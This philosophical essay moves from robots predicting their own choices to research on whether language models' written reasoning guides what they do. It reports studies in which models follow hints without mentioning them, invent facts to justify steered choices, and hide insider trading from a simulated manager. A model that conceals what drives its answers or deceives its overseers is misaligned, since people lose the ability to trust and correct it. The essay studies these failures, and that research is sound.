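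People don't have this problem. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but she still knows that taking the $5 would leave her with less money.

An obvious remedy is to make the robot slightly unsure what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. These agents must have a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that they give every possible sequence of actions and observations a probability above zero. An agent can meet this requirement by giving some small probability to the hypothesis that everything, including its own behaviour, is random. It can then always calculate the results of an action, but the answer may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that nearly always turns left and believes it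 would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to be a disaster, and if that is its only reason for turning left, it is reasoning badly.

Another remedy is for the robot to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from what happens. But doing something once, unexpectedly, may have different results from doing it routinely. A security guard who steals on an unforeseeable impulse might get away with it, while one who is generally disposed to steal won't get the job if the interviewer is a good judge of character.

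Meulemans and his co-authors also show how a program can predict its own choice without basing the choice on that prediction. In the simplest version, their agent compares its options using only its estimates of what each would lead to. It separately predicts what it will do, and this prediction becomes more and more accurate if the agent's initial hypotheses include the truth about both itself and its surroundings. In another version, the agent predicts its *later* choices and uses those predictions to make the current one, as Hieronymi's truthful witness does.

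### The robot and the bomb

McCarthy's simple program avoids the five-and-ten problem because its engineers supply the Result function and never require the program to prove anything about itself. Demski and Garrabrant would say that the engineers solved most of the problem themselves by separating the robot from the rest of the world in advance. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, tried to explain why a robot that models itself would have to make this separation.

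In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism*, McDermott imagines a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot's model of its surroundings uses the symbol R for the robot itself. The model predicts that the bomb will explode and, since the robot has no plans to move, that R will be destroyed. Because the robot has a standing order to avoid damage, this prediction causes it to look for a better plan, and it rolls away.

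An observer could describe all this as a chain of causes, but the robot can't complete the same description before acting, because its own use of its model is one link in the chain. If it tried to find out what it would do by simulating itself on a faster processor, the simulated robot would look for a faster processor too. The most it can usefully conclude is that R will be destroyed if it stays and won't be if it rolls away. McDermott infers that the robot has to mark R as exempt from causal laws when predicting R's actions. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it makes decisions using causal models in which the symbols for itself are exempt in this way.

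McDermott overstates the case when he calls a complete model of oneself incoherent. Demski and Garrabrant's program can refer to its own source code by a standard programming trick, but it can't simulate its decision all the way to the end as a step towards making it. The robot's exemption from causal laws also has to be narrow, because the robot must still apply those laws to its wheels and battery to work out whether it would get away in time.

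It is less clear what the exemption commits the robot to believing. McDermott says that a system of this kind will believe its decisions are undetermined, but he later allows that a robot may believe everything it does is caused. Both beliefs can be true if "undetermined" means only that nothing the robot has worked out so far settles what it will do. The exemption is then a rule about how to calculate, and a robot can follow it without having any false beliefs about physics, as can the determinist who chooses her clothes.

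McDermott adds that people can lose their freedom by ceasing to apply the exemption to themselves. An alcoholic might reason that he has decided to have a drink every previous morning, so he will do it again today and might as well have one now. He treats the drink like his next breath, which he can delay but not refuse. He may be wrong that he cannot refuse the drink, but believing this helps make it true.

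### Making up one's mind in steps

In the loop, the robot's choice is open until step 4 and then suddenly settled. Skyrms (1990), in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, describes a more gradual process, in which deliberation changes the probabilities an agent gives to its options. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of his model, uses a rule that works as follows. First, average the values of the options, weighting each by its current probability. If an option is worth more than this average, the difference is its "covetability", or Cov for short. Otherwise its covetability is zero. The new probability of an option A is

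P′(A) = (*k* × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (*k* + the sum of all covetabilities)

where a larger *k* makes deliberation slower.

Suppose recharging is worth 10, delivering is worth 12, and *k* is 1. The robot begins by giving each option a probability of 0.5. The average is 11, so delivering has a covetability of 1 and recharging has none. The new probability of delivering is (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.75. This raises the average to 11.5 and reduces the covetability of delivering to 0.5. The next probability of delivering is (0.75 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.83.

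| Step | Probability of delivering | Average value | Covetability of delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 11.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 11.75 | 0.25 |

After *n* steps, the probability of recharging is 1/(2*n* + 2). It never reaches zero, so if Joyce is right that a person has decided only when she is certain, this robot never decides. Its engineers could program it to act once an option's probability reaches 95%, which would take nine steps.

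The robot could learn that 12 is more than 10 faster by comparing the two values directly. Skyrms's model becomes useful when the values of the robot's options depend on how likely it is to choose each one. Huttegger (2023) describes the resulting feedback loop in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The probabilities of an agent's acts give it evidence about the world, this evidence changes the expected values of the acts, and the new values change the probabilities again.

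Suppose there is only one charger, and an identical robot is making the same decision at the same time. Our robot treats its own probability of recharging as the probability that the other robot will take the charger. Recharging is worth 14 if the charger is free and 6 if it isn't, and delivering is still worth 12. At the start, the charger is as likely to be free as not, so recharging is worth 10 on average and, as before, the first step raises the probability of delivering to 0.75. That leaves a 25% chance that the other robot will take the charger, so recharging is now also worth 12 on average, and deliberation stops. The robot could then choose at random, with a one in four chance of recharging. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, calls this the default mixed act.

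Contrary to Spohn's argument, this robot needs a credence about its own act, because it uses that credence to estimate how likely it is to find the charger free.

### Which outcomes are up to the robot?

So far, engineers have supplied the robot's list of options. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, objects that standard decision theories, too, explain how to choose between options but not how an agent identifies them. He wants to find the options in the agent's own beliefs and desires.

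Herrmann proposes that an agent takes itself to control something if the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes track how desirable they are, which he calls desirability tracking. Suppose the ward might send a message that it is in no hurry, which would make recharging the better choice. If the robot thinks the choice is up to it, then supposing it receives this message, it should be certain that it will recharge, and supposing it learns nothing new, it should be certain that it will deliver. Herrmann sets two conditions for complete control. For each option, there must be something the agent might learn (or nothing new, for the option it already prefers) that would make that option the best and raise its probability to one. And whenever the agent learns something that makes an option the best, that option's probability must rise to one.

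A robot might instead believe that an engineer tossed a coin last night and set its wheels according to the result. If it learned that the ward is in no hurry, it would find recharging more desirable but still assign it a probability of 50%. This robot is in the same position as Cohen's Betty, and it fails Herrmann's test, which an ordinary determinist can pass.

A weaker condition applies when the robot has only partial control, such as when it can only *try* to deliver. Learning a fact that favours an option should make that option more probable than the fact alone would. For example, hot weather might make delivering a bad idea and also tend to stall the robot's motors. Heat would then make delivery less likely even if the robot never noticed it. The robot seems to have some control only if noticing the heat makes delivery less likely still.

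On this account, the robot is unsure what it will do because it is unsure what it will learn before it has to act. Learning includes finishing a calculation, so the robot can still be deciding when no new message is on the way. If it knew that nothing it could learn would change its ranking, it would already be certain what it was going to do, and Herrmann says there would then be no decision problem. This seems too strict, since the robot has to notice that 12 is more than 10 before it has a ranking to rely on, but he could count that as learning too.

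Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is enough for an agent to regard itself as in control, and there are reasons to doubt it. Suppose the robot believes that a kindly operator reads all its messages and always steers it towards the option the robot scores highest. Its probabilities would track desirability perfectly, but the operator would be in control. Failing the test can therefore show that something is not up to the robot, but passing it doesn't guarantee that something is. To rule out the operator, we would have to add that the robot's own comparison of the options determines what it does.

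### A prediction on a screen

So far nobody has told the robot what it is going to do. Suppose its engineers install a screen that displays a prediction, and add two rules to its program. If the screen shows "deliver", the robot recharges, and if the screen shows "recharge", the robot delivers. Nobody can now show the robot a true prediction of its choice. But an engineer who knows the rules and can see the screen can easily predict what it will do, as long as she doesn't show the robot her prediction.

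The philosopher Amanda Askell discusses a human version of this in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* Researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. Their subject, Bob, defies any prediction he learns. If the machine gives an action a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine is accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. Askell points out that three assumptions can't all be true: that some process correctly predicts the outcome of every process, that another process defies any prediction it receives, and that someone can connect the two. Alan Turing's halting problem has a similar structure. No program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because anyone who had such a program could use it to build another that does the opposite of what the first predicts.

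Whether a prediction can be correct once the robot has seen it depends on how the robot responds. If the robot's chance of delivering were 100% minus the figure on the screen, a displayed figure of 50% would be correct. Under Bob's rule, no figure would be correct, because his behaviour flips at exactly 50%. A robot that did whatever the screen predicted would make every prediction correct, but it would also be easy to manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when an agent would fulfil any of several predictions, a predictor can control it by choosing which one to announce.

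The original robot, which compares scores, has neither problem. If the screen reads "deliver", it still finds that 12 is more than 10, and it delivers. The friend's prediction in Hieronymi's adoption example causes no problem either. So an agent that deliberates can receive a true prediction of what it will do. The defiant robot can't because it is defiant, and its defiance needs only two rules and no consideration of reasons for doing anything.

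### What does "I" add?

McDermott's robot uses the symbol R for itself, but it isn't obvious that this gives it anything like the thought "*I* should roll away". In his 1979 paper "The Problem of the Essential Indexical", John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he is making a mess. The trail gets thicker each time round, and Perry eventually realises that the torn sack is in his own trolley. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack only when he believed "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" here. Even the thought that John Perry is making a mess would lead him to check his trolley only if he knew that he was John Perry. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference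 depends on who uses it, and where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential when it plays this part in explaining action.

The same could happen to the robot. Suppose its map of the hospital includes every robot, and it learns that Robot 7's battery is nearly flat. If it is Robot 7 but has no record of this, it might send Robot 7 a warning and carry on with its delivery.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that action needs first-person thoughts. They think Perry's example is an ordinary case of knowing something under one name or description but not another. Someone might believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, but nobody concludes from this that action requires thoughts about Superman. In their view, an agent can act on beliefs and desires that are entirely in the third person, as long as it is able to perform the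 action they call for. An engineer could build Robot 7 this way, with a program that has no word for "I". The program would derive the instruction "Robot 7 is to recharge", and the robot's wiring would carry out any instruction addressed to Robot 7.

A functionalist can agree with much of this and still say that Robot 7 has a counterpart of "I", because a symbol counts as one by the role it plays. McDermott explains R, a robot's symbol for itself, by two connections. When the robot detects an object, it records that R knows the object is there, and when it has a plan for moving its own motors, it models R as carrying out the plan. In Robot 7, the name "Robot 7" has these connections, so it functions as "I" even though it looks like any other name.

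If the engineers copied the program into Robot 8, it would still derive instructions for Robot 7, and Robot 8's motors would ignore them. If the program instead uses a variable that stands for whichever machine it is running on, it works in both robots. Such a variable is self-locating, because its value specifies which of the things on the robot's map is the robot itself. A robot that has one can also be unsure which robot it is and then find out, as Perry did. So Cappelen and Dever seem to be right that a machine can act without a self-locating variable, but a program that has to work in different machines, or after someone has changed their labels, would need something like one.

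Copies also raise a problem that a variable doesn't solve, which is how much of what happens a robot should regard as its own choice. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, the same calculation settles what both do, even though each robot's variable picks out only its own body. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether such a robot should act as if it were controlling both. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to orthodox game theory, the twins should defect. The agents that Meulemans and his co-authors describe can treat their own cooperation as evidence that the twin will cooperate, and so cooperate.

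### A gap in the model or a question about reasons?

A Kantian might accept all of this and say that it misses the point. The robot's model has a gap where its next action should be, and the program fills the gap. But a tax form also has gaps to fill in, so having one isn't enough for deliberation. When Nadia wonders whether to help her friend on Saturday, she wants to know whether her friend's need is a good enough reason to give up her day, which is more than missing a piece of information about what she will do.

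The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that the gap is sufficient. The defiant robot also has a gap, which the words on a screen fill. But in the robot that compares scores, the gap is filled by an assessment of the options, in which the ward's need counts for delivering and the state of the battery counts against it. McDermott argues that engineers can't avoid building in something like this assessment. If a robot treats its own actions as open, they can't get it to take an action just by having its model predict that it will. They have to give it something that looks like a reason to prefer that action. He concludes that even robots must distinguish reasons from causes.

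He illustrates this with a robot looking for a baby in a burning house. If asked, the robot can explain that it is taking one corridor instead of another because there is less fire that way, but it can't give a reason for not wanting to be destroyed. It might say that its designers made it like that, but this would be the cause of its goal, not a reason for having it. Its destruction simply seems obviously bad to it.

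The hospital robot can use its scores to decide whether to deliver the parcel, but not to question how much a prompt delivery should count. Korsgaard would say that it therefore never steps back from what moves it. McDermott answers that reasons have to end somewhere, which is also true of people. But people can question any one of their standards by relying on the others, even if they can't question all of them at once. Neither McCarthy's nor McDermott's account gives a robot this ability or rules it out. A program could treat each of its weights as open to revision in light of the others.

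Such a program would have to distinguish correcting a weight from just changing it. Suppose the weight the robot gives to its battery falls by half. A memory fault might have caused this, or the robot might have noticed that it was counting the same risk twice, once as a flat battery and once as a late return to the charger. Both changes have causes, but only in the second case did the robot correct an error by its own standards. If it could do this for any of its weights, and acted on the results, the comparison with a gap in a form would no longer be fair. A Kantian could still ask Hussain's question of what makes these states thoughts about reasons rather than just numbers that affect other numbers. But she would then be objecting to functional accounts of thinking in general, rather than mainly to the robot's lack of a standpoint.

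## Do the reasons that language models give guide what they do?

The hospital robot's engineers can look up how much delivering promptly counts because they chose the number, but nobody chose the numbers inside a language model. A language model is a neural network, trained on a huge amount of text, that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models write a chain of thought before writing an answer or an instruction to a tool such as a search engine. The chain of thought is then part of the text that the network uses to calculate the probabilities for later tokens.

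A language model's written reasoning can read just like deliberation. In an example from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a user says "play baby Shark" to a model whose only tool sets the volume. The model writes that it has no way to play music, and tells the user so. We would naturally say that it declined because it lacked the right tool. But as the network processes the request, it also computes activations, long lists of numbers that it can use at every later step. The reply might depend on these and hardly at all on what the model wrote about the tool. So the written reasoning may determine what the model does, record only part of what determines it, or accompany the reply without affecting it.

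"The model acted for the reason it gave" can also mean several things. It may mean only that the missing tool caused the model to decline, which is what Davidson thought the word "because" adds. It may mean that the model treated the missing tool as a reason, so it would have replied differently if it had learned that the tool didn't matter. Or it may mean that the model knew what it would do by deciding it, as Nadia normally does, rather than by predicting or observing itself. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others.

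### Rewriting the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning causes its actions by changing that reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a model that looks at a scene, writes out its reasoning and then chooses a direction. When the experimenters substituted other reasoning, the model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, because the model followed the new text and did not use the images to correct it. In another test, they changed only the conclusion, so that one passage cited a sign pointing left to the elevator but concluded that the model should turn right. Performance fell by about as much.

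This is good evidence that the text causes the action, but it does little to show that the model treats what it writes as reasons, since someone guided by those reasons would notice that they supported the opposite action.

Some sentences in a model's reasoning affect its answer more than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only the cases in which reasoning made a large difference. A model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. This sentence came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, but often only 13–23% of the way through for gemma-4-26B. The reasoning after the jump still included checks and doubts about the answer, though the answer was already stable.

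The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, because changing half the numbers in it changed the answer in 28% of runs. Someone who adds up a bill twice usually gets the same total, but the second addition is still a check if a different total would have changed her mind.

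How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. They compared how early a probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer with how early another model could predict it from the chain of thought. On questions that mostly tested recall, the probe was far ahead from the start, and the rates at which the probe and the other model improved differed by 0.417. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.012. DeepSeek-R1 seems to write as though it were working out things it already knows, but to need the writing when a question is hard.

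Harder questions make a model's stated reasoning more likely to guide its answer only if the model is capable enough to handle them. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports a stricter test on two models. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where a novelist was born, and one step of its reasoning says that she was born in Ireland. The experimenters replace the activations at that step with ones from a version of the problem in which she was born in Norway. If the step guides the answer, the answer should change specifically to Oslo. The more capable model did better and more consistently on this test. As the tasks got harder, the weaker model's stated reasoning stopped guiding its answers.

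### Did the model decide before it reasoned?

Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether a model decides before it reasons. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would use a tool, using activations recorded before the models wrote any reasoning. The probes scored above 0.9 on both models and both sets of tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched predictions from probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

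But a decision can be predictable before it is made, so the researchers also intervened. They averaged a model's activations in cases where it used a tool and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. They then steered the model by adding this difference to its activations in new cases, or subtracting it. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction. Steering with an unrelated difference reversed none.

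The steered models often produced reasoning that supported the new choice. When asked for "Baby Shark", the steered Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user might want the song and that the available tool was for volume, so it should set the volume to 100. Two other models judged how the reasoning had changed. On one set of tasks, they agreed about 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that it had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the choice.

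These are clear cases of rationalisation, but they don't show that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began. The researchers applied the steering during the reasoning as well as before it, so it may have changed the action by changing the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that can either act or abstain. Researchers could hardly predict its decision with probes until the end of its reasoning. The probes' score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and then rose to 0.976. But a probe used at the end may simply detect what the model has just written.

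### Leaving out the cause

Another method is to add a known influence to the question, rather than alter the reasoning, and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the chain of thought only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained with rewards for exploiting hints did so more often, but still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

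Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong option. In 10,276 runs, a written hint made the model switch to that option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates for single models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Bigger models were not reliably more open. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

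| What the hint said about the wrong option | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it in the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

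These figures depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the figures in the table by judging whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Young's other method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, found that the models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time. So they nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases they seem to have given something else as their reason. The choice of hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them here, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's.

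Young also searched the final answers and found phrases about the hints in about 28.6% of them, compared with 87.5% of the chains of thought. He takes this to suggest that models suppress their recognition of the hints. But the models' instructions were to select one option, not to explain their choice, so a model could leave the professor out of a short answer without suppressing anything.

Models may also fail to mention a hint because they can use it without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with complex ones that a model has to work out. All eleven models followed some simple hints without mentioning them, but they rarely used a complex hint without revealing it in their reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B was the clear exception. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1 needs its written reasoning mainly for hard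 questions.

Sometimes a model works backwards from a hint to produce its reasoning. The review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added "the answer is 4". By tracing the model's internal computation, they found that it had written down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A reader would mistake the 0.8 for a reason for the answer. The review also cites other researchers' warning that tests with hints can exaggerate how often models hide what influenced them. A hint can influence a model at many points. To find them, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, propose holding a response fixed, adding a suggestion to the prompt, and seeing which of the model's next-token probabilities change.

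### A decision with stakes

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that was closer to practical deliberation than exam questions about what is true. Each model had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, for instance in a hospital or a bank, and explain its decision in a few sentences. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

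Suppose inspecting loses 30 points and any problem the model misses makes the launch fail. If there is a 10% chance of a problem, launching without inspecting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 points on average. Inspecting, and cancelling if there is a problem, is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. If the chance is 70%, launching without inspecting is worth −75 and inspecting is worth 0. A model that made this calculation would inspect only in the second case.

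At least 92% of the models' explanations for inspecting weighed costs and benefits in roughly this way. But when the stated probability rose from 10% to 70%, the share of cases in which a model inspected changed by at most 21 percentage points. My calculation is simpler than the real scenarios, because a trivial problem might not make a launch fail. Even so, the models responded to probability much less than you would expect from their explanations.

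Tafveez then changed one feature at a time in cases where it might affect the decision. When he raised a probability, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in at least 92% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. When he replaced a reference to scattered records with a statement that a report might exist, the models reversed 48–80% of their decisions, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned the change.

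The models' stated reasons match their behaviour when it comes to the cost of inspecting. Removing this cost led them to inspect in 91–100% of the cases where they had previously declined, and they nearly always gave the lower cost as a reason. This is some evidence that they treat cost as a reason against inspecting.

### People also invent reasons

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that humans often give false explanations of their own behaviour. The classic source is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

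Language models have done something very similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which the first option was the correct answer to every example question. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions too.

Both results show that a sincere and sensible explanation isn't enough to establish why someone acted. They don't show that stated reasons never guide anyone. Nisbett and Wilson picked a cause that no shopper would regard as a reason for buying stockings, and the designers of hints do much the same. A shopper who says she bought stockings because her old pair had a hole is probably right. Explanations are easier to check in models, because researchers can run the same question again without the hint, but they can't have a shopper repeat her first choice.

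### When is a cause also a reason for the model?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in models and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of the code randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the system changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

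The names caused the mistake, but they could have done so in different ways. They might have triggered a familiar pattern, or Gemma might have treated them as evidence of what the code does, as a hurried programmer would. One could try to tell these apart by adding a note that the names are misleading. If Gemma then worked through the arithmetic, it would be treating the names as something that further information can undercut, which is part of treating them as a reason. The same test would work for Young's professor, with a note that the professor was joking. Checking only whether a hint changes an answer, and whether the model mentions it, doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

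Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no behavioural test could show that a model gives reasons. He argues that a model's reports about itself are causal facts, even when they are accurate, whereas giving a reason means making a commitment. He thinks that only someone whom others can challenge and hold to account can make a commitment, and that only the people in a conversation with a model meet this condition.

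Fenoglio may be right about commitment, but commitment is a separate matter from whether a consideration guides what a model does. A model could respond to the news that the professor was joking even if nobody would hold it responsible for its answer.

### Knowing more than an outsider

Most experiments on models' self-knowledge test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access. They don't test whether a model knows what it will do by deciding to do it.

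In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, but its predictions were poor when the behaviour involved long outputs, such as writing a story.

Later results conflict. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares 21 open models' answers to questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities they gave to strings of words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other's behaviour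 as well as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond, though success on one task did not guarantee success on another.

Singh and colleagues describe another 2025 paper, in which Song and co-authors argue that a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues add that even this isn't enough for introspection, because a model might do well just by running through the hypothetical situation and seeing what it comes up with. But people do something similar when they work out what they would choose by considering the options, so this ability may be more like a deliberator's knowledge of their own mind than looking inward would be.

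### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tested whether models can detect concepts planted in their activations. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as bread, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

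Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows awareness of an injection. They tried to push four open-weight models towards a concept using only the wording of the prompt, and the models often reported an injection anyway. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. The criticism may not fully apply to Opus 4.1, because it had to name the concept to count as succeeding, and Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

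Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model knows its own choices. He asked Opus 4.1 which word a sentence brought to mind, but forced it to answer "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that, and it usually said that the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the concept of bread after the answer, didn't have the same effect.

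People can be fooled like this too. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Opus 4.1 was better at noticing the switch, although it is easier to deny having chosen an irrelevant word than a plausible face.

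The experiment suggests that the model checks its answer against what it had been about to output. This check is a kind of memory, which can be accurate or mistaken. When Nadia decides to help, she doesn't check her decision against an earlier state of herself.

### A secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks whether a model always has a choice to remember. He told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly one of ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point contained the same text, so the network was in the same state each time. When he then asked which option the model had picked, the answers were spread across all ten. The model can't have been recalling a choice made earlier in that run, because nothing distinguished one run from another before he asked.

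When the prompt instead specified number 8 as the model's secret choice, the model gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. Once a model had stated its own choice, it kept that choice about 99% of the time.

Unlike a person who has silently made up her mind, the model in this game had no choice to report until one appeared in the text. It then treated a choice someone had assigned to it much like one it had made. This counts against saying that it knew its choice by making it. A model that wrote its choice in a private chain of thought and could read it later would have something to remember, but it could still learn what it had chosen by reading the text, as any other reader would.

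### Does the objective explain the behaviour?

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader that received an inside tip. It often used the tip and then hid this from its manager. One possible explanation is that it lied to protect its profits. Shkolnikov tested such explanations by recreating the situation for Gemma and Qwen and measuring how strongly each model favoured a false report over a true one.

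Both models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. So whether a report could mislead its reader affected their preference. But the effect almost disappeared when Shkolnikov framed the question negatively.

He then told the models that their objective was to maximise quarterly returns. If that objective guided them, it should have made them conceal more when concealment protected the gains and less when concealment forfeited them. Gemma's preference for concealment rose by 12 points in the first situation but also by 3 in the second, and Qwen's rose by 9 and 4. This doesn't fit the explanation that they were pursuing returns, but the evidence is weak because the models did not reliably register what was at stake. Telling them outright to present the trade as the result of public analysis had a much larger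 effect, raising concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with giving them only a reason to conceal.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment on deception establishes that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, because in every case the objective might have come from the prompt, the training data or the software around the model.

This combines two questions that are better kept apart: whether an objective explains what an agent does, and whether it came from outside the agent. A manager may tell a shop assistant to sell more umbrellas. If the assistant then moves them to the door when it rains, and would move them elsewhere if they sold better there, the objective of selling umbrellas explains what she does, even though it came from her manager. Experiments can test whether an objective explains a model's actions by changing which action serves it, as Shkolnikov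 did with returns. They can't show that the objective has no outside source, since training and prompts help cause everything a model does. But if an outside source were enough to stop an objective from being the model's own, a determinist would have to say that people have no objectives of their own either.

### Teaching a model why

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, it said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the Spec's principles matter.

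Suppose a company teaches one copy of a model never to reveal a patient's address, and teaches another copy both the rule and the reason for it, that someone might use the address to harm the patient. The company could then test both copies on cases neither has seen. In one, a patient asks the model to read back her own address so that she can check it, which the rule forbids even though the reason doesn't apply. In another, a stranger asks which bus a patient takes home. The reason applies here, although the rule doesn't mention bus routes. If the copy that learned the reason does better in both cases, the reason has probably affected what that copy does as well as what it says.

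The company could also teach a third copy that the purpose of the rule is to avoid giving out old addresses. That copy should become more willing to share an address that someone confirmed this morning. If it behaved just like the copy that had learned about harm, the content of the reason would make no difference.

Asking the models to explain their refusals would be a much weaker test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations that their system had checked by experiment. A large model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but a small one did not improve. The new explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't occur.

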